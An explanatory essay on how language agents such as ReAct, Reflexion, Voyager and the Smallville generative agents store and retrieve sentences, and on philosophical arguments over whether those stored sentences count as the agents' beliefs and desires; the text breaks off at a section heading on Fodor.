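# Language agents and whether their internal representations have meaning and goals

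## What a language agent is, and what it would be for its states to have meaning

A language agent is a computer program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. The program describes the situation to the model in words, the model writes a thought or a command, and the program carries out the command. Agents of this kind write software, search the web, play games, and act as the residents of simulated towns such as Smallville. Between steps they keep notes in ordinary sentences. A note like "Isabella is planning a party" looks much like a belief, and unlike most sentences in computer files, it helps cause the agent's behavior. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that makes it a belief, and about whether such an agent wants anything. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how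 these agents work.

### From continuing text to acting

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe the model as a distribution P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token at position i given all the tokens before it. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are plausible next tokens. To generate a paragraph, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and keeps repeating these steps.

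The text given to the model is the prompt, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Running the model does not change its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, therefore treat it as a function without memory, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. If you give the model your name in one call and leave it out of the next, the second answer cannot draw on it. Chatbots seem to remember because the program around the model adds the earlier conversation to every new prompt, without showing this to the user. When the conversation grows too long for the context window, some code has to select what to leave out.

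That surrounding code is the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness). Stripped down, an agent's scaffold looks like this:

```
store = empty list
repeat:
    observation = describe(surroundings)               # observe
    notes = search(store, observation)                 # retrieve
    prompt = self_description + aim + notes + observation
    thought = model(prompt)                            # reason
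    action = model(prompt + thought)                   # act
    carry_out(action)
    add observation, thought, action to store          # store
```

Only two of these lines involve the neural network. The rest are ordinary code, including the search that selects which notes the model gets. An agent that seems to have forgotten something may well still have it in a note on disk that the search didn't return.

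*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines reasoning with acting by enlarging an agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all strings of language. When the model produces a string from L, called a "thought", it does not affect the environment and receives no observation. The thought only extends the context from c to (c, thought), so it can influence later steps only by being in the prompt.

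*ReAct* tested this on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, where a task might be to find some paper and examine it under a desk lamp. With the best of six prompts, the agent succeeded in 71% of 134 games. With the best prompt that used the same worked examples but left out the thoughts, it succeeded in 45%. Agents without thoughts lost track of their surroundings, and one kept issuing commands for a pepper shaker in a sink that didn't contain one. The researchers also took a failed run, deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. This was a single run, and the hints gave the agent extra help, but it shows that editing a thought can change what the agent does. *ReAct* describes such editing as a way to modify the model's "internal belief".

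*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It attributes ReAct's success to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the thoughts. If that is right, the model is copying the examples more than it is learning from them how to reason.

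### What agents keep

A thought in ReAct lasts only as long as the run. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. After a failed attempt, a language model receives the record of the attempt and the verdict on it, then writes a short criticism, for instance that a different action at some step would have avoided the later mistakes. The scaffold stores this text and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, it keeps the last three criticisms. Over successive trials the agents completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. Agents that retried without criticisms stopped improving at around the sixth trial, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that some studies of self-reflection used data labels that revealed the answer. This concern applies to some extent to Reflexion's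 question-answering experiments, in which a grader compared each answer with the correct one and reported success or failure. It applies less to ALFWorld, where a crude rule could trigger the criticism if the agent had repeated an action more than three times with the same response or had taken more than thirty actions.

An agent's notes can also be program code. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the agent plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a short program for a task, such as fighting a zombie with a sword, and the scaffold runs it and feeds any errors back for another draft. When a separate call to GPT-4 classifies the attempt as successful, the scaffold saves the program in a library, indexed by a list of numbers computed from its description. For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs that match best. In a fresh world with an empty inventory, the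 agent needed an average of 18 rounds of prompting to make a golden sword with its library and 30 without it. A different agent, AutoGPT, had failed every attempt at the four test tasks, but with Voyager's library it succeeded at least once on three of them. These results are uncertain because there were only three attempts per task, but part of the skill seems to be in the files, since another program could use them.

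Sumers and colleagues proposed CoALA, a framework that gives these designs a common vocabulary. It takes its kinds of memory from older AI architectures such as Soar, which themselves drew on psychology. Working memory holds the current context, episodic memory past experiences, semantic memory facts, and procedural memory skills. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) classes Reflexion's criticisms as episodic memory; Voyager's programs are procedural. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names facts and experiences separately but gives them the same rules for updating. A fact should give way when better evidence arrives, whereas the record of an experience can simply fade. This engineering objection also raises a philosophical question. If an agent's store contains "the stove is on" and "the stove is off" and nothing ever reconciles them,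 we can reasonably ask whether the agent has any view about the stove.

Agents in commercial use in 2026 keep text files too. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent Claude Code, says that every session begins with a fresh context window. Users write instruction files, named CLAUDE.md, that contain coding standards and the like, and the model writes its own notes from the corrections it receives. The scaffold loads both at the start of a session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes. According to Anthropic, Claude treats all this text as "context, not enforced configuration". The documentation advises users who need to block an action for certain to install a hook, which is ordinary code that intervenes before the agent uses a tool. A hook works whatever the model writes, whereas a written instruction such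 as "never delete the database" has an effect only through the model's processing of it.

### What a label proves

Programs with "beliefs" are older than language models. In belief-desire-intention designs, which go back to the late 1980s, the programmer sets up separate data structures for beliefs, desires or goals, and intentions. Sensor readings update the beliefs, a function works out the options, a filter turns some of the options into intentions, and the program acts on those intentions.

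Calling a program's data structures "beliefs" is very little evidence that the program has beliefs. If a programmer replaced "beliefs" with "list_7" throughout the code, the program would do exactly what it did before. Such names can also be applied to very simple systems. Sumers and colleagues recount how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, wrote a thermostat as a handful of rules, one of which turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. One could call the temperature reading a belief and the 70 degrees a goal without changing what the thermostat does. If belief-desire-intention programs had beliefs, they had them because of what their data structures did.

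If "list_7" replaced "stove" in every note and observation, a language agent's behaviour would probably change, because the model has learned from human writing what people do with stoves but nothing similar about list_7. So the words in the agent's notes affect its behaviour in a way that the programmer's labels did not. This alone doesn't show that the words mean something to the agent.

### A false note about a stove

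Suppose an agent controls a character in a simulated house. At eight o'clock the character sees a lit burner, and the scaffold stores the sentence "The stove is on." Ten minutes later, someone else turns the stove off while the character isn't looking. At half past eight the scaffold retrieves that sentence, the model writes "I should turn the stove off before I leave," and the character walks to the kitchen.

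The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical thing that represents, in this case a string of characters in a file. Its *content* is what it represents, that the stove is on. A German sentence with the same content would be a different vehicle. The note's *causal role* consists of its causes, such as the lit burner, and its effects, such as the walk to the kitchen. Those effects also depend on the agent's aim. If the agent's instructions read "keep the house safe", the note leads the character to turn the stove off, and if they read "make soup", the same note might lead it to fetch a pan. An aim has content too, but an aim is achieved or not achieved rather than true or false.

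The note is false and the character acts on it anyway, which makes this a case of *misrepresentation*. Philosophers put a lot of weight on such cases. A representation can be wrong, whereas smoke from a stage machine is not wrong about a fire, because smoke is not a claim about anything. A theory of content therefore has to explain how a state can represent a stove as lit when the stove is cold. Any theory that equates a state's content with whatever circumstances the state happens to accompany cannot explain this, because it leaves no room for error.

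The note in this example is still true as a record of how things were at eight o'clock. It is false only because the agent uses it at half past eight as a claim about the present. How a system uses a sentence may therefore help determine what the sentence represents. If so, two agents could store the same string with different contents.

Real agents make errors like this. Shinn and colleagues report that a common failure in the ALFWorld games occurred when an agent "thinks" it has an item it does not have and continues to act on that for many steps. Whether the agent literally thinks this is the matter in dispute. Without stored criticisms, the agents' hallucination rate settled at 22%, with no sign of recovery.

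It is also unclear where in the agent the mistake is. It might be in the stored text (the sentence in the file), the written reasoning (the remark about turning the stove off that the model produces just before the action), or the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing the prompt). The weights are a poor candidate, since they stay the same when somebody turns off a stove. They presumably hold whatever general knowledge the model has about stoves, and for a similar reason Yu Su, in *Language agents*, counts them as the agent's main long-term memory, with the context as its working memory.

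Sometimes an agent's written text and its network's activations don't match. If the prompt contains both the old note and a fresh observation of a cold burner, the activations might track the cold burner while the file still reads "on". A model might also write down a reason that played no part in producing the action. The text is easier to check than the activations, since a person can read and edit it. Sumers and colleagues consider the network's opacity its main disadvantage compared with older systems, whose rules are legible.

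### Cause, meaning and ownership

Researchers can at least test whether the state causes the behaviour, by deleting the note or changing "on" to "off" and seeing whether the character still goes to the kitchen.

A state can cause an agent's behaviour even if its meaning plays no part. For example, an agent might load only the first 200 lines of its notes. A long entry about fonts could push a line about passwords past the cut-off and so change how the agent handles passwords, but any text of that length would have done the same. To find out whether a state has its effect because of what it means, one has to vary meaning and wording separately. If the meaning matters, a paraphrase should leave the behaviour unchanged, and a small edit that reverses the meaning should reverse the behaviour. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* gives some evidence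 that agents can fail the paraphrase test. It reports that ReAct is susceptible to trivial changes in its worked examples, such as the use of synonyms. Because the changes were to worked examples, and the models were from 2024 or earlier, this is only indirect evidence about the notes that agents write for themselves.

Computer hardware responds only to the physical form of its inputs, just as neurons respond only to electrical and chemical signals. Someone might argue that meaning can therefore never affect what a computer does, but to use this argument against a language agent, they would need to explain why it doesn't also apply to brains.

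It is unclear whether the meaning of the agent's note is the agent's own. A shopping list causes a shopper to buy milk because of what it means, and a paraphrase would work just as well. But the list's meaning is *derived* from the people who write and read such lists. Thoughts seem to have *original* meaning, which they have without anyone needing to interpret them. The agent's note differs from the shopping list because its reader is part of the system. A model wrote the note and a model takes it as input, and no person need ever look at it, which suggests that the meaning belongs to the agent. However, the model learned to use "stove" from sentences that people wrote about their stoves, which suggests that the meaning is still theirs. Theories of belief and desire differ in how much they require. Some require only that a state dispose the agent to act in the right ways, while others also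 require an inner representation with the right content.

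## How the agents of Smallville turn sentences into action

Smallville is a simulated town, much like the one in the computer game The Sims, with houses, shops, a college, a park, a pub and a cafe. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) populated it with 25 language agents and ran the simulation for two days of game time. All 25 agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation only. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The researchers wrote a paragraph describing each resident but did not script their actions. The agent loop generated the residents' behavior, and nearly all the information passed around the loop was in sentences.

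### A town translated into English

John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper "who loves to help people" and who is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music theory, and he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind and nice. The scaffold splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory in a list called the *memory stream*. A fact about John's household, an opinion about a neighbour and something like an aim therefore all start out in the same format. Each entry consists of a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved.

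The town is a data structure on a server that records where everyone is, what they are doing and what state each object is in. Ordinary code translates this data into English for the model. If "stove" comes under "kitchen" in the data, the model receives "there is a stove in the kitchen". At every time step, the server sends each agent information about everything within a fixed visual range, and the agent's memory stream records observations such as "The refrigerator is empty".

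The model writes a sentence about what the character is doing now, for example "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". To locate the action, the scaffold prompts the model to choose among the areas in the agent's memory, then among the rooms and objects inside the chosen area. Standard video-game path-finding code then walks the character there. The scaffold also uses the model to determine how actions change objects. When Isabella is making espresso for a customer, the scaffold prompts the model separately for what happens to the coffee machine, and the server changes the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee".

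Each agent has its own copy of the map, which covers only the places the agent has seen. The scaffold updates a place on this copy only when the agent returns there. This design therefore allows errors like the stale note about a stove in the previous section.

Users can intervene in the simulation by typing. If a user changes the state of Isabella's stove to "burning" while she is making breakfast, she turns off the stove and remakes her breakfast. A user can also write to an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the text as an instruction. When a user told John, as his inner voice, that he was going to run against Sam in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

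### Which memories reach the prompt

The full memory stream was too long for the model's context window, and Park and colleagues note that it could distract the model anyway. Summarising all of it worked badly. Asked what she was passionate about, Isabella gave a bland answer about collaborations and the cleanliness of the cafe. The scaffold therefore scores every memory against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as will fit:

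score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power *h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. It starts at 1 and drops to about 0.89 after a game day. Each retrieval resets *h* to 0, so memories that the scaffold retrieves often keep a high recency score.

The model rates a memory's importance when the memory enters the stream. The rating is a whole number from 1 to 10. In the prompt, 1 is "purely mundane", like brushing teeth, and 10 is "extremely poignant", like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave 2 to "cleaning up the room" and 8 to "asking your crush out on a date".

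Relevance depends on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts about similar things get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows a and b, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a student is talking to a classmate about a chemistry test, memories of the teacher should score high on relevance and memories of breakfast should score low.

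These three quantities have different ranges, so the scaffold rescales each of them across the memories in the stream with the formula (x − min) / (max − min), which makes the lowest value 0 and the highest 1. The scaffold then adds the three rescaled values with equal weights.

Suppose Maria asks Isabella what is happening at the cafe this week, and Isabella's stream holds only three memories. The memories and numbers in this example are invented.

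| Invented memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency (rescaled) | Importance (rescaled) | Relevance (rescaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 20 | 0.905 (0.00) | 8 (1.00) | 0.85 (1.00) | 2.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 5 | 0.975 (0.78) | 3 (0.17) | 0.75 (0.60) | 1.55 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 2 (0.00) | 0.60 (0.00) | 1.00 |

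If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will include the party, even though that memory has gone longest without retrieval. But if the model had rated the party 3 instead of 8, the importance ratings would run only from 2 to 3, and rescaling would give both the party and the chemistry test a 1. The chemistry test would then score 2.38 and the party 2.00, so the model would write Isabella's answer from a prompt that didn't mention a party. A single rating that the model produced hours earlier can therefore determine whether a plan has any effect on what the agent does now.

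Rescaling also makes recency matter more. Over two days the raw value can only fall from 1 to about 0.79, but after rescaling the oldest memory gets a 0 and the newest a 1.

In a real retrieval shown by Park and colleagues, someone asks Isabella what she is looking forward to most. The stream contains many entries like "refrigerator is idle", but "ordering decorations for the party" and "researching ideas for the party" rank highly, and she answers that it is the Valentine's Day party she is planning at Hobbs Cafe. Other developers have borrowed the rule. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of the Mesa-LLM library for building simulations, credits the Smallville design for its scheme of rescaling scores and adding them with weights.

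### Conclusions drawn from memories

An agent that has only a list of observations answers some questions poorly. When a user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which of the people he knew he would choose to spend an hour with, the agent with only observations picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he ran into more often than anyone else, but only in passing. To choose better, the agent would have to notice that Klaus and Maria, another person he knew, both care about research.

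The scaffold handles this with *reflection*, which it starts whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. In practice this happened two or three times a day. The scaffold gives the model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that those memories can answer. The model writes questions like "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" Each question then serves as a query for the retrieval rule, which can bring back older memories and earlier reflections. The scaffold numbers the results, and the model writes five insights from them, citing the supporting statements by number. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The scaffold stores each insight in the memory stream with pointers to the entries it cites. When the stream included reflections, Klaus chose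 Maria.

Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form trees, with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements about the character above them. The pointers let a person trace a conclusion back to its evidence. But Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the cited entries support the insight, so a bad inference would be added to the stream just as a good one would, and later reflections could build on it.

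Most prompts open with a short summary of the character, which also comes from the stream. Park and colleagues explain in an appendix that the scaffold renews this summary at intervals. It retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about its recent progress, and has the model condense them. New experiences can therefore change who the agent is supposed to be. Something like this happened to Isabella. Other residents suggested adding a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, although neither fitted her character. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely, had made the agents too agreeable.

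### Why Klaus ate lunch three times

If the scaffold's prompt to the model contains only Klaus's background, the time of day and a question about what he should do now, Klaus has lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. Each answer is reasonable by itself, since a student might well be eating at any of those times, but the model produces each one without reference to the others.

A stored plan keeps each character's actions consistent over the day. Each morning the model receives the character's summary and an account of the previous day, and writes an agenda in five to eight chunks. Eddy's includes classes from 10:00 am and work on his music composition from 1:00 pm to 5:00 pm. The scaffold then has the model break a chunk into hours, so that Eddy brainstorms ideas at one o'clock and takes a break at four. The model next divides the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, such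 as a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying up at 4:50. It fills in these details only for the near future to avoid wasted work. Every entry has a place, a starting time and a duration. With a plan, Klaus eats lunch only once, at Hobbs Cafe at noon, then works on his research paper in the library at one and goes for a walk in the park at three.

The scaffold stores plans in the same memory stream as observations and reflections, and selects from all three when it retrieves memories. Plans can also change. At each time step, the scaffold passes new observations to the model and prompts it to decide whether the character should carry on or react. For example, when John comes home early and sees Eddy taking a short walk, the scaffold retrieves memories about Eddy from John's stream, including that Eddy is composing a piece for class and likes to walk in the garden while he thinks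 about music. The model outputs that John could ask about the composition. The scaffold then has the model rewrite John's plan from that moment on and generate the conversation one line at a time, using each speaker's own memories. Eddy replies that he has been taking walks to clear his head and get some inspiration.

### From one intention to five guests

The party is the best-known event in Smallville, and it required many of these steps to work in a row. Park and colleagues describe most of it in ordinary prose and quote only a few of the sentences involved. Those sentences appear in quotation marks below, and the rest is a reconstruction from the events they report and how the architecture works.

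| Agent | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | The researchers' seed: an intention to plan a party at Hobbs Cafe, 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14 | When she sees friends and customers, at the cafe or elsewhere | She invites them |
| Isabella | "ordering decorations for the party" | As she plans the afternoon of February 13 | She decorates the cafe |
| Maria | Her friendship with Isabella, and Isabella's request for help | During their conversation at the cafe | She agrees to help decorate |
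| Maria | The party, and a crush on Klaus from her seed description | That night, when she talks to Klaus | She invites him, and he accepts |
| Klaus, Maria and three others | The invitation, with its time and place | As they plan and live through February 14 | They arrive at Hobbs Cafe at 5 p.m. |

All this started from two ideas supplied by people, not the single one described in the abstract of *Generative Agents*. The full paper shows that the researchers also wrote Maria's crush into her description. The crush accounts for the romantic part of the story, though nobody told Maria to connect it with the party. The language model presumably made that connection easily because it had learned from a great deal of writing about Valentine's Day.

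Twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about the party by the end, and seven of them did not come. Park and colleagues interviewed the seven. Three said they had conflicting commitments. Rajiv, a painter, was one of them, and said he was focusing on his upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to attend. Their memory streams contained the invitation, and it affected what they told an interviewer, but it did not lead them to go to the cafe. A likely explanation is that a question about the party causes the invitation to be retrieved and added to the prompt, while nothing in an ordinary afternoon does. The model wrote Rajiv's answer after the event, so the show may be what kept him away or just a plausible excuse.

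More strangely, Tom told an interviewer that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at it, "if one is happening!" His plan to talk to her there and his memory of hearing about the party were separate sentences, and the scaffold retrieved only the plan for the prompt. A person who remembered the plan would normally take it for granted that there was a party.

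### What the two days produced

To measure how news travelled, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party and about Sam's candidacy for mayor. At the start, only Isabella knew of the party and only Sam knew of his candidacy. After two days, thirteen agents (52%) knew of the party and eight (32%) knew that Sam was running. A model can easily say yes to such a question without any basis, so the researchers searched the agent's memory stream for the conversation that had supplied the information, and they found one for every yes.

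They also asked each agent about every other agent, at the beginning and at the end, and counted two agents as acquainted if each knew of the other. Of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 residents, the share who knew each other, called the network density, rose from 0.167 (about 50 pairs) to 0.74 (222 pairs). Of 453 answers about knowing another resident, six (1.3%) had no basis in the memory stream.

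These checks make it credible that information moved through the town by means of stored sentences. It is less clear how typical the outcome was, because the figures come from one run, with no comparison run in which, for example, retrieval was switched off. The checks also don't show whether a town of people would have passed on the news at a similar rate.

The agents also did some odd things. Several went to the bar for lunch once they had learned that it existed, which Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) compares to a day-drinking problem. Agents walked into shops that had closed at five. Some entered a dorm bathroom meant for one person while another student was using it, because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several. Park and colleagues propose calling it a "one-person bathroom". They didn't report testing this, but the proposal shows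 they thought the error came from the room's description. The agents had access to the room only through that description, and the model filled in the rest from what is usual for dorms.

### Interviews with parts removed

The party shows that the whole system can work. To find out which parts of it matter, Park and colleagues ran an *ablation* study, in which researchers remove components to see what changes. At the end of the two days, they asked the agents 25 questions, five each about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. One was "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" and another began "Your breakfast is burning!" The agents answered with the full architecture, without reflections, without reflections or plans, and without anything from the memory stream. The researchers also hired one crowdworker per agent to watch a replay of its life, read its memory stream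 and answer in its voice.

A hundred other people each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream. For one question from each category, they ranked the five answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a relative of the Elo system for chess players. The full architecture scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and the version without reflections or plans 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and the version with nothing from the memory stream scored 21.21. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory.

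The agents' answers changed with the stored text they could access. Abigail had met Rajiv but denied knowing him when she had no access to her observations. When she had access, she described his enthusiasm for poetry and artwork. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, but without her reflections she had no idea what he would like for his birthday. When she could use them, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

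Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full architecture and the version with no memory. These standard deviations measure uncertainty in each condition's TrueSkill rating, not how much individual answers vary, so the gap doesn't mean that nearly every answer from the full agent beat nearly every answer from the other. The researchers removed components cumulatively. Removing reflections lowered the rating by 3.01 points, removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.24, and removing observations too lowered it by another 4.43. No condition removed plans alone, so the 1.24 points measure only what plans add to an agent that already has no reflections.

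The removal also happened only at the interview. All the agents had lived their two days with the full architecture, and the stripped-down versions drew on whatever memories of those days they were allowed. Park and colleagues had a good reason for this, since separate runs would have drifted too far apart to compare. They expect the true differences to be larger. But this design means the experiment measured what agents said about their lives, not how they lived them. Klaus's three lunches illustrate what happens without a plan, but Park and colleagues did not run the whole town without plans.

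Park and colleagues intended the crowdworkers only as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do. They had to replace the answers of four of the 25 workers because these were not in coherent sentences or not in character. The agents did better than hired strangers pretending to be them, so "more believable than humans" would be a misleading summary.

Agents with the full architecture also made mistakes. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election too closely. Isabella knew that Sam was running and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though she and Sam had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". The name in her notes led the model to use what it had learned about the eighteenth-century economist, and the answer mixed the two men.

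### What believability can show

Believability is an old aim in the design of game characters. A believable character gives an illusion of life, as the characters in Disney films do, and for some purposes that is enough. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language models in social simulation, describes such agents as highly valuable in games and role-play, where a plausible story matters more than a match with real mechanisms, provided only that designers guard against invented facts. The Smallville ratings are somewhat stronger than an impression of lifelikeness. The judges had seen the agent's life and could read its memories, so a high rank is some evidence that an answer fitted them.

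A rank cannot show how an agent produced its answer. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reproduce a phenomenon from the plausibility of its mechanism. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, an agent might answer as a friendly cafe owner would without any internal process resembling the cafe owner's. The Smallville ablations partly address this problem by showing that particular stored texts affect the answers, but they don't show what the network does with those texts.

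Convincing individual agents also do not guarantee a realistic society. Stanford HAI quotes Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher, as saying, "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." Zhao and colleagues find that research on these simulations often treats evidence about single agents as evidence about the group without justifying the step. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, report that many studies rely only on subjective judgments of believability. They add that a model may reproduce social events from its training text instead of generating them through the agents' interactions. A Valentine's Day party where someone asks out her crush is an obvious candidate. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that simulations can become "persuasive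 narratives rather than scientific instruments".

Park and colleagues did not claim that their agents really wanted or decided anything. They explain in a footnote that describing agents as doing things and going places is shorthand, and that the agents' behaviours, like those of animated Disney characters, "do not imply genuine agency". The ratings could not have settled whether the agents wanted anything, because judges rated only the answers, and an agent that wanted a party could give the same answer as one that only wrote what such a person would write. Some philosophers have since argued that the stored sentences of agents like these are beliefs and desires. They base this on what the sentences do inside the architecture, not on how lifelike the agents seem.

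## The view that an agent's stored sentences are its beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents like those in Smallville can literally have beliefs and desires. They think the best candidates for these are sentences in the agent's memory stream. An agent's belief that the stove is on would be a sentence with that content, and a desire would be a sentence to the effect that the agent desires something.

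A diary also contains sentences, but it has no beliefs. On this view, a language agent differs from a diary because its scaffold has the model turn the stored observations and aims into plans and actions. People explain each other's actions in much the same way. For example, we might say that a friend bought balloons because she wanted the room to look festive and thought balloons would help. Philosophers call this kind of explanation folk psychology, or commonsense psychology.

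In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are easier to make safe than other AI systems, partly because people can read their aims and plans. They explain in a footnote that this argument would work even if the agents only behaved as though they had beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* needs the agents to actually have them, because it concludes that some existing AI systems may well have welfare, in which case harming them would matter morally.

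They go through the leading theories of belief rather than defending one of their own. They start with the theories that require the least of an agent's internal structure, and argue that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. If they are right, we can attribute beliefs to Isabella without first settling what belief is.

### What the agents are disposed to do

Dispositionalists hold that believing or desiring something is a matter of what one tends to do across a range of actual and possible circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which come to roughly this:

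- An agent *desires* that P if it tends to do things that would make P true, supposing its beliefs were correct.
- An agent *believes* that P if it tends to do things that would satisfy its desires, supposing P were true along with everything else it believes.

The two "supposing" clauses allow for error. When a character walks to the kitchen because of an out-of-date note about a lit burner, the walk achieves nothing. But it would have helped keep the house safe if the burner had still been lit, which is all the definition of belief requires.

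The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state, so no single action can show what an agent believes. A character who turns the knob on a stove might believe the burner is lit and want it off, or believe it is off and want soup. We can tell which only by looking at what else the character does and would do. A dispositionalist therefore has to ask whether an agent's dispositions, taken together, are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

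Isabella does fairly well on this test. She invites people to her Valentine's Day party, orders decorations and gets Maria to help. These actions would tend to bring about a party if her notes were correct. *AI Wellbeing* overstates her efforts by saying she meets with every resident of Smallville to invite them, when only twelve others had heard of the party by the end. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* also exaggerates in saying that everyone in town is talking about Sam's chances in the election by the end of a day. Only eight residents, including Sam, knew of his candidacy after two days. Even with the smaller numbers, Isabella's behaviour shows a pattern that the goal of a party would explain.

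It is less clear that a sentence in the memory stream gives an agent the right dispositions. Four residents had the invitation in their streams and told an interviewer they were interested, but they never planned to go. They were disposed to talk like someone who believed there was a party and wanted to attend, but not to act like one. They may still have had beliefs, since people forget parties too, but their case shows that what a stored sentence disposes an agent to do depends on when the scaffold retrieves it. On a better version of the proposal, an agent believes P if it has a sentence with that content and the scaffold would usually retrieve the sentence when P mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, since they already appeal to the architecture as a whole.

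They add that desire may also direct attention, as the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu have suggested. They note that an agent's goals in Smallville help determine whether it attends to something new. They presumably mean the step where the scaffold has the model decide whether a character should continue its plan or react.

### What an interpreter would conclude

Interpretationists start from the position of someone trying to understand a stranger. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and has to work out both together from behaviour. He held that such an interpreter, if fully informed, could learn all there is to a speaker's beliefs. For Daniel Dennett, any system whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

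Isabella's conversations over the two days would seem disconnected to someone who didn't know about the party. They make sense if her goal was to hold a party, and so does the order of events at the cafe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that an interpretationist should credit her with that goal.

Dennett, as they present him, accepts an interpretation of a system as having beliefs only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This keeps the standard from being too easy to meet. One can interpret a thermostat as having beliefs, but the interpretation fails the test because a few rules already predict everything the thermostat does. Isabella passes because nobody could predict her invitations by working through the network's weights, and the scaffold's code would not help much either, since the same code also runs pharmacist and student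 agents.

Even so, some things in Smallville are easier to explain by treating the agents as artefacts. Klaus's three lunches would be baffling if he remembered having eaten, but they make sense given how little the prompt contained. No sensible set of beliefs fits Tom's remark about a party that might not be happening, but the retrieval of one sentence without another explains it. Attributing beliefs and desires to the agents therefore explains much of what they do, but tends to fail where the scaffold left something out of the prompt. An interpretationist could reasonably credit Isabella with wanting a party and hesitate over what Tom believed about it.

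Dispositionalism and interpretationism don't require an agent to have any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple program trained by rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. These theories therefore give only limited support to the claim that an agent's stored sentences are its beliefs and desires. If a sentence in Isabella's file stated that she hated parties but everything she did promoted one, an interpreter who knew all her behaviour should conclude that she wanted the party. The sentences might cause her behaviour without being her beliefs and desires. To show that they are, we would need a theory that considers the agent's internal structure.

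### Fodor's conditions and the claim about English

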